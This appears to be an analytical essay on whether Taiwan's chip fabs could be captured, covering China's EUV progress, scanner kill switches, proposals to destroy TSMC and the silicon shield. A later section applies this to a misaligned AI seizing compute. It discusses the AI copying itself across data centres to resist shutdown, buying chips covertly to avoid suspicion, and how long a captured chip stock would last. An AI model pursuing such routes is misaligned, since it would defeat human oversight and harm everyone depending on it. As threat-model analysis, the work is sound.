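China's attempt to build its own EUV scanner was largely secret until December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to two people with knowledge of the project. Some worked under false names. Huawei helped coordinate the wider effort, which involved thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes.

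The team completed the machine in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The team used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, but still lacked optics as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

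Little has become public about the Shenzhen machine since then. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by Tsinghua University alumni, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair that autumn but did not switch it on. It claims more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while the sources in ASML's production scanners deliver roughly 600. With the same mirrors and resist, a wafer that needs 10 seconds of exposure at 600 watts would need 400 seconds at 15. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure its light where the plasma produces it, while ASML measures it after the collector. Staff at the fair said the source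 was three to five years from mass production and that they could not import some key parts, according to *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

A scanner needs more than a light source. Its mirrors must not distort the pattern, and it must move the wafer under the light with an error of only a few nanometres. It has to do this thousands of times a day, with suitable masks and resists. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came out in 2019.

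AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might mass-produce 5 nm-class chips with its own EUV machines. It judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production 12 to 14 years after those shipments, and adding the same interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, which counts from the start of each side's EUV development, gives 2038 to 2044.

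These estimates rest on one company's experience, and China could be faster. It already knows that tin droplets work, whereas ASML first tried xenon. It also has state money, former ASML staff and better AI tools for research. But it could be slower, because its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss and TRUMPF had, and its chipmakers have barely begun work on EUV resists. UBS also thinks Chinese EUV tools are unlikely within a decade. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says China could manage a single demonstration but probably not high-volume production in that time.

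The government's target and these forecasts are compatible, because a single slow machine with a very low yield could produce a working chip in 2028 or 2030. But to replace ASML, China would need dozens of machines that run reliably every day, and the parts to repair them.

### What captured fabs would add

All these forecasts assume that China has no complete EUV scanner to study. TSMC owns a large share of the EUV scanners ASML has made, so if China captured the fabs undamaged, it would have many to study.

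The scanners would be most useful for testing. Chinese engineers could fit their own light source to a scanner whose optics already worked, or try a Chinese resist on a machine known to print well. At present a bad result could come from the light, the mirrors, the resist or a later step, and the engineers have no good machine to compare theirs with. They would also get the etching and inspection machines in TSMC's fabs for the steps after printing.

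The people who build and run the scanners might be worth even more than the machines. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the scanners would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. ASML employs thousands of people in Taiwan, many of them local, and TSMC's engineers helped make EUV work in mass production. An occupier that won over a few hundred of these people would gain knowledge that China now acquires by recruiting one person at a time.

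There is also a good case that capture would add little. Chinese companies have had ASML's DUV scanners for many years and have taken some of them apart, yet China's own immersion scanners are only now leaving the factory, in very small numbers and with Japanese parts. Engineers can measure how smooth a finished mirror has to be, but they can't learn from it how Zeiss polished and coated it. ASML depends on about 5,100 suppliers, and most of what they know is outside Taiwan. Studying the scanners closely would also take some of them out of production.

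A large gain is more plausible for spare parts than for whole machines. To keep a captured fleet of scanners running, China would need to copy only the parts that wear out, starting with the droplet generators and collectors. These are hard to make, but much easier than a complete scanner. Replacements would be useful even if they came late. If most of the scanners had stopped after two years and China produced a usable droplet generator in the fourth, technicians might restart many of them, provided someone had kept the machines clean and the other modules still worked.

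Capture might therefore enable China to maintain EUV scanners several years sooner. It would probably help China less in building new ones, because the main obstacle there is manufacturing the optics.

### Older fabs

Taiwan also has many fabs that don't need EUV. They use 28 nm and larger processes to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. TSMC owns some, and smaller foundries such as UMC own others.

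China could staff these fabs fairly easily. Its own foundries already make the same kinds of chips, and TSMC has trained mainland workers at its plant in Nanjing. Chinese companies can also supply many of the etching, deposition and cleaning machines, and their technicians have long experience with ASML's older scanners.

But even these fabs still depend on imports. Most of the scanners and nearly all the DUV photoresist are foreign. According to AI Futures Project, a group of Chinese academics and chip executives recently proposed a fully "self-controlled" 28 nm production system as a national goal, which implies that China doesn't have one yet.

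An embargo after an invasion would probably cover mainland fabs as well, and the captured fabs would then compete with them for the same photoresist and spare parts. If China had enough photoresist for only half its own production, capturing another fab would not produce any extra chips. The captured machines would help only as a source of parts.

More supplies might get past the embargo to older fabs, because more companies sell older parts and resists. But China also needs these fabs less. It already has so much capacity for older chips that it sets their price, as Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. Taiwan's older fabs are therefore the easiest for China to capture in working order, but they would add the least to what it already has.

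### How much China could capture in late 2026

Whether an army can capture a fab depends on what the conqueror can supply, so the answer differs between conquerors and changes over time. A state with no chip industry could not maintain even a 28 nm fab under an embargo. The embargo protects the fab only while the conqueror lacks substitutes, and that protection ends for each input once a domestic supplier is good enough.

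The judgements below are about China in late 2026. They assume that China takes the fabs undamaged, that many of the engineers stay and work, and that the embargo mostly holds.

| Degree of capture | Leading-edge fabs | Fabs at 28 nm and above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the plant | Yes | Yes |
| Run it | Probably, for some months | Yes, until imported resist runs short |
| Maintain it for years | Probably not; perhaps a reduced fleet in the early 2030s | Uncertain; likely if the embargo leaks |
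| Upgrade it to the next generation | Very unlikely before the late 2030s | Possible, but only on a small scale until China makes many more scanners |

The judgement on maintaining leading-edge fabs is the least certain. Three developments would change it: a Chinese EUV resist that works in production, a reliable Chinese supply of droplet generators and collectors, and Aishengna scanners that make good wafers at SMIC without Japanese parts. The third would show that China can replace an entire lithography supply chain, though an older one.

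## Deliberate destruction, and whether the loss would deter an invasion

China could run Taiwan's leading-edge fabs only if it captured them undamaged, and ASML, Taiwan or the United States might disable or destroy them first. An invader would then get little from the fabs, whatever supplies and engineers it could find. Premise 6 of the uncapturability argument is the further claim that the prospect of this loss deters an invasion, but a government could accept the loss and still go to war.

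### Switching off the scanners

ASML and TSMC have ways to disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invades, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, published in May 2024 and based on anonymous sources. Two of the sources said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could shut the machines down remotely, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

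A fuller version of the story in the Bangkok Post says that the shut-off applies to EUV scanners and that ASML can force it as part of the scanners' regular servicing and updates. ASML probably told its government that it had such a switch. But the switch's value in a war depends on how it works, which neither company has explained.

If a scanner shuts down only on command, an attacker could cut the fab's outside connections before ASML sends one. ASML could instead make each scanner check in regularly and stop if it got no answer, but then a broken cable could halt production in peacetime. Somebody also has to decide when to act. TSMC would lose valuable production if they acted on a false alarm, but waiting for certainty might leave soldiers in control of the fab.

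A software lock would leave the mirrors, lasers and droplet generators intact. Chinese engineers could try to bypass it, perhaps with help from TSMC's staff. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts that let them do part of the maintenance themselves and access the machines' systems. Even if the engineers failed to bypass the lock, they could study the scanners or strip them for parts.

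A working switch would still stop EUV printing on the first day, whereas captured scanners might otherwise run for months before they needed ASML's help. A conqueror could not run a leading-edge fab until its engineers bypassed the switch. The switch would not stop Taiwan's older fabs, which use DUV scanners.

### The Broken Nest proposal

In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) wrote that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They therefore recommended a more drastic approach, deterrence by punishment, rather than trying to convince China that an invasion would fail. This means ensuring that even a successful invasion would do China more harm than it was worth.

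The main punishment would be the destruction of TSMC's plants. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to cripple China's high-tech industries during the war and for years afterwards. They wanted the United States to plan the evacuation of Taiwan's chip engineers, and Taiwan to prepare missile strikes on Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. Other threats included sanctions and American approval for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. They didn't think any one of these threats would be enough. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that the United States had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

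Chinese leaders might doubt that Taiwan would carry out the threat, since destroying its most valuable industry would do the Taiwanese little good once the island was falling. McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would go off automatically once an invasion was confirmed. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, says that the idea came partly from *The Three-Body Problem*, a series of Chinese novels in which humanity holds off an alien invasion by threatening to expose both civilisations to attack by others. An automatic trigger makes the threat easier to believe, but an error could then destroy TSMC in peacetime.

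McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded. But Germany could buy the ore, so it had a good alternative to invasion. China can still buy many kinds of chips from Taiwan, but American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced AI chips. A threat to destroy the supply of those chips deters China less because it is already cut off from them.

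### Support in Washington, objections in Taipei

Several American politicians and officials later took up the idea. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, argued for destroying the fabs and compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940, after France surrendered to Germany. At a conference that May, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned threatening to destroy the fabs as one idea for deterring China, but said it was not necessarily the best. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later chose as the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote in February 2024 that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan," according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

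O'Brien's comparison is weaker than it looks, because Germany might have been able to use captured warships fairly quickly, while a captured fab would need a constant supply of foreign materials. Britain's attack killed almost 1,300 French sailors and badly damaged its relations with France. An American strike on TSMC would similarly kill or impoverish people the United States claimed to be helping.

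Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC. In October 2022, Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that this was unnecessary because the company could not keep producing without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In 2023, Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said Taiwan would not tolerate an American attempt to blow up TSMC.

*Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agrees with Chen. It argues that Washington could stop the fabs by barring American companies from supporting them. It also argues that the threat helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023, Chinese state media discussed an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase in March. If people in Taiwan came to believe in such a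 plan, they might trust the United States less and be less willing to resist an invasion.

Eric Chan, of the US Air Force, disputed McKinney and Harris's view of Beijing's thinking. Cliff (2022), a China specialist at the US Army War College, summarises Chan's reply in a podcast also called *Broken Nest*. Chan thought that destroying the chip industry would add little to the enormous economic damage that any war over Taiwan would do to China. He doubted that a government with decades of experience in crushing popular resistance would fear an insurgency. He also did not accept that Taiwan was drifting towards independence, since most people there preferred the status quo in polls.

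Cliff mostly agrees with Chan about what China would lose in a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, and a war would probably end most of that trade. But he thinks McKinney and Harris's proposal has some merit, because anything that would make an invasion more damaging to China helps to deter it.

### Would destruction add anything?

The council's most important objection to bombing the fabs, that they would stop anyway without foreign help, depends on the embargo working quickly and lasting. A conqueror might run an undamaged fab for months, and might restart it if the embargo later collapsed. Destroying the fabs would prevent both, and would also keep Chinese engineers from copying the scanners' parts.

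The fabs might be damaged even if nobody sets out to destroy them. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites a US congressional commission's warning that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage fab equipment, which could take months or years to repair or replace. A power cut during the fighting could therefore cause some of the destruction that the Broken Nest plan calls for.

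The threat to destroy the fabs adds the most deterrence when Chinese leaders don't believe the argument that the fabs can't be captured. Suppose getting the captured fabs into useful production would be worth $500 billion to them. If they see a 20% chance of doing so, a completely believable threat lowers the expected value of an invasion by $100 billion. If they also see only an even chance that anyone would carry out the threat, it lowers that value by $50 billion. But if they are 90% sure they could run the fabs, a completely believable threat lowers it by $450 billion.

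Destroying the fabs would also deny them to everyone else. Even if Taiwan defeated the invasion, or trade resumed under a settlement, the world would still lack the chips. A 2021 industry study cited by McCallion estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. A remote lock on the scanners would do less lasting harm, because ASML could presumably lift it afterwards, but it would leave China the hardware to study.

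### The silicon shield

The name "silicon shield" comes from the newspaper article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000). Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, wrote it when Washington was debating a missile shield for East Asia. He meant Taiwan's computer hardware industry in general, then the world's third largest, rather than leading-edge chips.

According to Asia Times, Addison argued that the United States would fight for its supply of Taiwanese technology, as it had fought in 1991 to drive Iraq out of oil-rich Kuwait. In a newer version of the idea, China holds back because its own economy needs Taiwan's chips. Addison's version works only if Beijing expects the United States to intervene, while the newer one could work even without that expectation.

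Neither version requires the fabs to be impossible to capture. If China could seize them in working order, the United States might have even more reason to fight, while China would have less reason to worry about its own supply. The Chinese version depends more on the fabs being impossible to capture, because then China could not invade and still keep the chips.

Both versions have critics in Taiwan. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield's guarantee a "comforting illusion" and argues that if Americans fought for Taiwan, it would be to preserve the regional order, not TSMC.

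### An aim older than the chip industry

Beijing wanted Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and provoked crises in the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and 1958. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were poor and agrarian. If so, Beijing wouldn't invade to capture TSMC, and destroying the company's factories wouldn't deter an invasion.

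The objection is strong against premise 6, which treats the fabs as a prize. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 and working fabs at 10, and expects to lose 105 in a war. It then expects a net gain of 5 from invading. If it learns that it can't capture the fabs, it expects a net loss of 5 and doesn't invade. But if it values Taiwan at 150, it expects a net gain of 45 even without the fabs. The fabs can change Beijing's decision only when it is already close to indifferent about invading.

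China's leaders have long wanted to recover Taiwan, but Mao Zedong was willing to wait. He told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that it was better for Taiwan to remain in American hands for the time being. The damage from a war, including the loss of chips, could persuade a later leader to wait too. But Cliff thinks that if China's leaders believed they were about to lose Taiwan permanently, they would accept almost any losses to prevent it, because their hold on power partly depends on recovering it.

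McCallion adds that if the loss of Taiwanese chips is what deters China, Beijing can wait until it makes enough of its own. If Beijing is already willing to fight the United States, which would do China far more harm, the loss of chips is unlikely to stop it. Even if this is right, the shield could delay an invasion and give Taiwan time to prepare, because China will probably depend on others for leading-edge chips into the 2030s.

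It is hard to tell from the past whether Taiwan's chips have deterred China. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney says that Taiwanese and American forces could have sunk an invasion fleet from the mid-1950s to about 2004. Economic reasons aren't needed to explain why China didn't invade during most of that period. Since then, China has become stronger and Taiwan's chips have become more important, but a war would also have harmed China in many other ways. Harris advises Taiwan to keep several kinds of deterrent because nobody can be sure which one is working.

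### What the loss would cost

*The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, New York Times, February 2026) reports the findings of a confidential 2022 McKinsey study for the Semiconductor Industry Association. The study estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. Many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

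Other estimates cover different events. McCallion and Mickle between them give these figures:

| What happens | Estimated loss | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion in revenue for makers of electronic devices | McCallion |
| Taiwan's factories go offline | $2.5 trillion in the US and $2.8 trillion in China | Mickle |
| Other countries impose sanctions on China like those on Russia | $2.6 trillion worldwide | McCallion |
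| There is a conflict over Taiwan | More than $10 trillion worldwide | Mickle |
| The US and China fight a severe war for a year | 5–10% of GDP in the US and 25–35% in China | McCallion |

The first two rows both describe a loss of chips, but the $490 billion covers only the companies that build electronic devices. The McKinsey figures also include damage to the rest of the economy, such as carmakers that can't finish their cars. Those figures depend on how easily companies could redesign products or find other chips, which is hard to predict for a shock this large. The industry and the Biden administration, which encouraged the study, wanted support for American factories, and alarming figures helped their case.

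McKinsey assumed that Taiwan's factories had stopped. If China captured them in working order and went on selling chips, the losses would be smaller. The figures therefore estimate the effects of a shutdown and can't show that the factories are impossible to capture. They also predate most of the American controls on AI chips and the surge in spending on AI. Since then, the United States has probably become more dependent on Taiwan's best chips, while China has lost legal access to many of them.

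We can't infer from these sums how large a loss Beijing would accept. In 2021, American officials briefed chip executives on the danger to Taiwan, and some of the executives asked why Xi Jinping would attack when it would hurt China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told them to reconsider any doubts that autocrats would accept such losses. The war in Ukraine shows that the prospect of large economic losses isn't always enough to prevent an invasion, though it doesn't show that China will do the same.

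### When the rival loses more

A state may also accept a loss if its rival loses more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. On McKinsey's figures, however, China would lose 16% of its output and the United States would lose 11%.

AI chips could instead give China a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China has less to lose if production stops, because export controls cut it off from the best chips made in Taiwan. The United States depends on the same fabs for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe that this lead would soon become decisive, they might attack to end the supply.

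Suppose the United States has 200 units of AI computing power and adds 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China has 30 and adds 10 a year, 2 of them from Taiwan. If trade continues for three years, the United States has 500 units and China 60, a ratio of about 8 to 1. If Taiwan's fabs stop producing at the start of those three years, the totals are 230 and 54, a ratio of about 4 to 1. As in this invented example, an attack could narrow the gap without closing it, because the United States would keep the chips it already had.

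If Beijing wanted to deprive the United States of chips, it would not need to capture anything. Missiles or a blockade could stop production more easily than an invasion. The Broken Nest threat to destroy the fabs would not deter Beijing, because carrying it out would achieve Beijing's aim.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most. They point out that China's economy is fragile, its army has hardly any recent combat experience, and its leaders may not believe that human-level AI is close. The motive also weakens when Washington lets China buy more Nvidia chips, because China then has more to lose if Taiwan stops making them.

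### Moving production to America

A January 2026 trade deal between Taiwan and the United States revived the argument about whether new American fabs weaken the shield. Newsmax's *Taiwan Deal Fuels Semiconductor Growth in Ariz* (2026) reports that Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and Taiwan committed to invest more than $250 billion in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the Taiwanese needed to make Trump happy because he was "the key to protecting their country". Sam Bresnick, one of the two analysts who see the shield becoming a target, said the idea of a shield was "fracturing". Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that the island would remain the centre of chip production.

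Lutnick aimed to bring 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States, according to a CNBC report reposted in MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a more modest target of domestically producing 40% of the advanced chips America needs by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan's government called moving 40% of its capacity "impossible".

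The shift will probably take years. Under what Taiwan calls the N-2 rule, TSMC's foreign fabs must stay at least two generations behind its most advanced technology at home. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told CNBC that he expects the shield to stay strong until the end of the decade. Mickle reports that even after $200 billion is spent on American plants, the United States would make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.

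Even a large shift would affect each version of the shield differently. It would weaken Addison's original version, because Americans who could get chips from Arizona would have less economic reason to fight for Taiwan. It would weaken the Chinese version less, because China couldn't count on the new fabs to replace Taiwan's chips in a war. It would also reduce the temptation to attack to slow American AI, because the United States would lose less. Pham and Scholten think the wider supply network protects Taiwan more than TSMC does, so for them the location of TSMC's fabs is only part of the question.

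Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that the investment could strengthen America's ties to Taiwan rather than loosen them, as others expect. He fears that a larger economic interest in a Taiwanese company could help draw the United States into a war with China. That interest could be strong at first, because TSMC's American plants will depend on the company's engineers and research in Taiwan for some time. Once the plants could run without them, Americans would have less to lose if Taiwan fell.

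The years before the new plants are ready could be the most dangerous, because Beijing would have more reason to act then if it wanted to slow American AI by stopping Taiwan's production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to depend heavily on Taiwan until at least 2030, because research and advanced packaging are moving more slowly than the fabs.

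## What a misaligned AI would gain by seizing computing hardware

An army that captured Taiwan's fabs to get chips for its country would survive if the fabs stopped working. A misaligned AI would need chips to run, so it could do nothing more once its last computer stopped.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, makes this point in an essay called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI means transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with such a system to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that humanity could lose that conflict without the AI winning it, for these reasons:

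- The AI runs on electricity from a grid whose power plants people operate.
- Countless parts of that system can break, and people make and fit the replacements.
- GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator, last about 5–7 years, and then someone has to replace them.
- Making new GPUs takes a worldwide supply chain and engineers' tacit knowledge.

An AI that killed these people would therefore destroy the system that keeps it running. Mark Liu made a similar argument about an invader seizing TSMC.

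AI Impacts considers four objections. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but unless it had tested the whole supply chain, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. It might test them beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factories and power plants much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might force or persuade the right people to help until it had learned their skills, but it would need a great many people all over the world. It might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes this, but points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone.

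All this counts against the scenario where an AI suddenly kills everyone without preparing, but it doesn't show that an AI could never do without people. One reader complained that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious ways to reduce it. An AI could also take over without killing anyone, and how much it depends on others changes with what happens to people.

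### The chips that exist and the chips still to be made

The stock of compute is the chips that already exist, and the flow is the new chips made each year. An army that seized TSMC's fabs would be trying to capture the flow, which requires photoresist, scanner parts and other fab supplies. An AI that took over a data centre would get part of the stock. Those chips are already finished, so they need electricity, cooling and a network, but not photoresist or help from ASML.

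The argument that advanced chip factories can't be captured is about producing new chips, so it doesn't show that existing chips are safe from seizure. The new owner of a captured data centre can use it straight away, which isn't true of a captured chip factory.

Even a fixed stock of chips could be very useful to a misaligned AI. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. More chips would let an AI run more copies of itself, run each copy faster, or train a better successor. People would also be unable to use those chips to run AI systems that might oppose it.

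The production of new chips matters in a long contest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10 million AI chips and makes 5 million more each year, and that 9% of all working chips fail every year. An AI seizes 1 million of the 10 million chips, and its opponents keep the rest and the chip factories. If neither side captures any more chips, after five years the AI has about 620,000 working chips and its opponents have about 26.5 million. The opponents' advantage has grown from 9 to 1 to more than 40 to 1.

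### If people resist

If an AI controlled some data centres and most of the world wanted it to stop, its suppliers could refuse to serve it, as they could refuse an invader who had captured a fab. A utility can cut off a data centre's power in seconds, while an embargo on a captured fab might take weeks or months to stop production.

Unlike an army occupying a fab, an AI without robots or human helpers can't stop a technician from pulling out a cable. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists airstrikes, sabotage, kill switches and power cuts as dangers for an AI that still depends on a few data centres. It concludes that an AI could kill everyone without endangering itself only if it had first moved to hardware with an independent energy supply.

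The weakest part of that argument is its assumption that only a few data centres would be involved. Unlike a fab, an AI can copy itself over the internet to any suitable computer it can break into. Its opponents might have to shut down data centres in many countries, including some that run banks and hospitals. This would hurt the opponents too, just as an embargo on a captured TSMC would hurt the governments that imposed it. Some might prefer to keep the data centres running, especially if the AI went on providing services they needed.

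Cutting off inputs after a takeover, as premise 2 assumes, is therefore easier against an AI than against China if the AI is in a handful of known buildings, and harder if it is not. Either way, an AI in open conflict with most of the world would get hardly any new chips, because the fabs, toolmakers and materials companies would all be on the other side.

### If people work for it

An AI might instead gain control of the world while people went on living and working in it. It would then control every supplier, including TSMC, ASML and the German companies that make ASML's lasers and mirrors. Premise 2 fails completely in this case, because no one outside the AI's control would be left to impose an embargo.

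Premise 3 still holds. The AI would need engineers to trace defects, align scanners and polish mirrors, and controlling their employers would not give it the engineers' knowledge. It would be in a similar position to the occupiers Peter Liberman studied, most of whom profited even without willing workers.

AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it much harder to win over everyone it needed than a small, chosen group. That is true if each person has to agree to serve a hostile AI. But most people in the chip supply chain have never met the head of their company or its customers. They might keep working for wages under a government that answered to an AI, and some might not know that it did.

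A few engineers could quietly lower the yield, as they could under a human occupier. An AI that could read every sensor in the fab would be harder to fool than a foreign officer, provided it understood the process about as well as the engineers did. But it would then need the engineers less, and mainly for manual work, so it would be most exposed to sabotage while it was still learning from them.

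### If people are gone

The essay by AI Impacts considers the case in which everyone dies, so every premise applies at once. Nobody would be left to deliver fuel, repair pumps or make photoresist. The machines, their data and the engineers' written records would remain, but whatever only the engineers knew would be lost.

Still, an AI alone on Earth would have an advantage over China after a conquest of Taiwan, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. If China took the fabs and they stood still for ten years, it would be hopelessly behind Intel and Samsung. For the AI, the "useful time" in premise 4 lasts until too little of its hardware still works, which depends on how fast the hardware fails. What the AI could do in that time depends on whether robots under its control could rebuild production.

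| Premise | People resist | People work for the AI | People are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hardware needs continuous inputs | True | True | True |
| 2. The takeover ends those inputs | True if utilities and governments act together | False | True, all at once |
| 3. The AI also needs people's knowledge | True | True, but they might supply it | True, and only written knowledge remains |
| 4. The AI can't replace what it lacks in time | Probably true, because its opponents keep building | Matters less while people keep working | Depends on robots and on how long the stock lasts |

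### Buying chips

An AI might avoid the problems of seizing hardware by buying or renting it instead. If it acted through a company or a government, it could order chips from Nvidia, rent data centres and hire technicians, and the suppliers would have no reason to refuse. Huawei got wafers from TSMC by ordering through other companies, and an AI with no record of hostility would arouse less suspicion than Huawei did.

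The post *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses a sudden leap to AI far more capable than any human. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that such an AI could earn or steal a great deal of money within days or weeks, and then get people around the world to do what it wanted by hiring, persuading, tricking or threatening them. In a similar discussion, another writer suggested that a company with such an AI could buy ASML outright or outbid it for its suppliers' goods.

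Even a buyer with plenty of money has to wait for fab capacity and a grid connection, and a very large order attracts attention. But any ambitious AI company faces the same delays, so the delays wouldn't show that anything was wrong. The dependence on suppliers that Liu describes protects against a dangerous customer only if the suppliers know which customers to refuse.

An AI that could buy chips would gain little by seizing them. By buying, it would keep the chips it already had, a supply of new ones, and the people who maintain both. It would lose all of these once it revealed itself.

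### How often AI chips fail

Companies rarely report how many of their AI chips fail permanently, but more often report how many times a failure interrupted a training run. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs that have to stay synchronized, so a single fault can stop all of them.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures in AI training. That is about one every three hours, or roughly 17 a year for every 100 GPUs (419 ÷ 54 × 365 ÷ 16,384). The study also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which is nearly the same rate per GPU. The estimate may be based on Meta's figures, so the agreement may mean little.

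Other clusters had very different rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which is about faults in data-centre networks, cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that at best averaged 56.6 hours between failures, or about 5 a year for every 100 GPUs. It also describes an earlier Meta run on 992 older A100 GPUs, which had to restart about every 14 hours, or 63 times a year for every 100 GPUs. Most of those restarts can't have been caused by chips dying.

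An interruption can come from a software bug, a network fault or a GPU that works again after a reset. If about half of the interruptions in the Llama run came from faulty GPUs or their memory, the annual GPU failure rate would be about 9%. The rate of permanent losses would be lower if technicians could get some of those GPUs working again.

The most detailed evidence about the chips themselves comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025), which used two and a half years of error records from the A40, A100 and H100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for the GPUs' memory as for the rest of their hardware. The least reliable part was the GPU System Processor, a small controller that helps manage the chip. The paper estimates that a larger system would need 5–20%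 more GPUs than its work required, to cover for those out of service. If each GPU were available 99.9% of the time, a quarter of that reserve would be enough.

Newer chips can be less reliable than older ones. H100s run less than a third as long as A100s between memory errors, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Field studies have also found computer hardware failure rates well above manufacturers' specifications, according to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026).

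All these clusters had technicians, spare parts and clean, cooled rooms, and they ran their chips very hard. An AI without human help would lose the technicians, but it could run the chips less intensively.

### How long a captured stock would last

If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. Half remain when *t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

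| Chips lost each year | Half remain after | Share left after 10 years | One in 100 remains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 60% | 90 years |
| 9% | 7 years | 39% | 49 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 11% | 21 years |

The AI Impacts lifetime of 5–7 years falls between the lower two rows. If this is an average and chips fail at a constant rate, 13–18% of them fail each year, and half have failed after three and a half to five years. However, published lifetimes often describe when owners replace a chip rather than when it breaks. A company scraps a working GPU once a newer one does the same job with much less electricity, but an AI that couldn't get newer ones would keep it.

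The rate would not stay constant for decades. Some chips have defects that show up in the first months, and after many years solder joints crack and the wiring inside the chip wears away. This makes the last column the least reliable, especially since nobody has run a modern AI chip for anywhere near 49 years.

An AI could slow the losses by running the chips cooler. Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of ageing is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* depends on the kind of damage. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 50°C ages about one-eighth as fast as one at 80°C. Running cooler slows only the damage that heat causes, and doesn't prevent leaks in pipes or cracks in joints from repeated warming and cooling.

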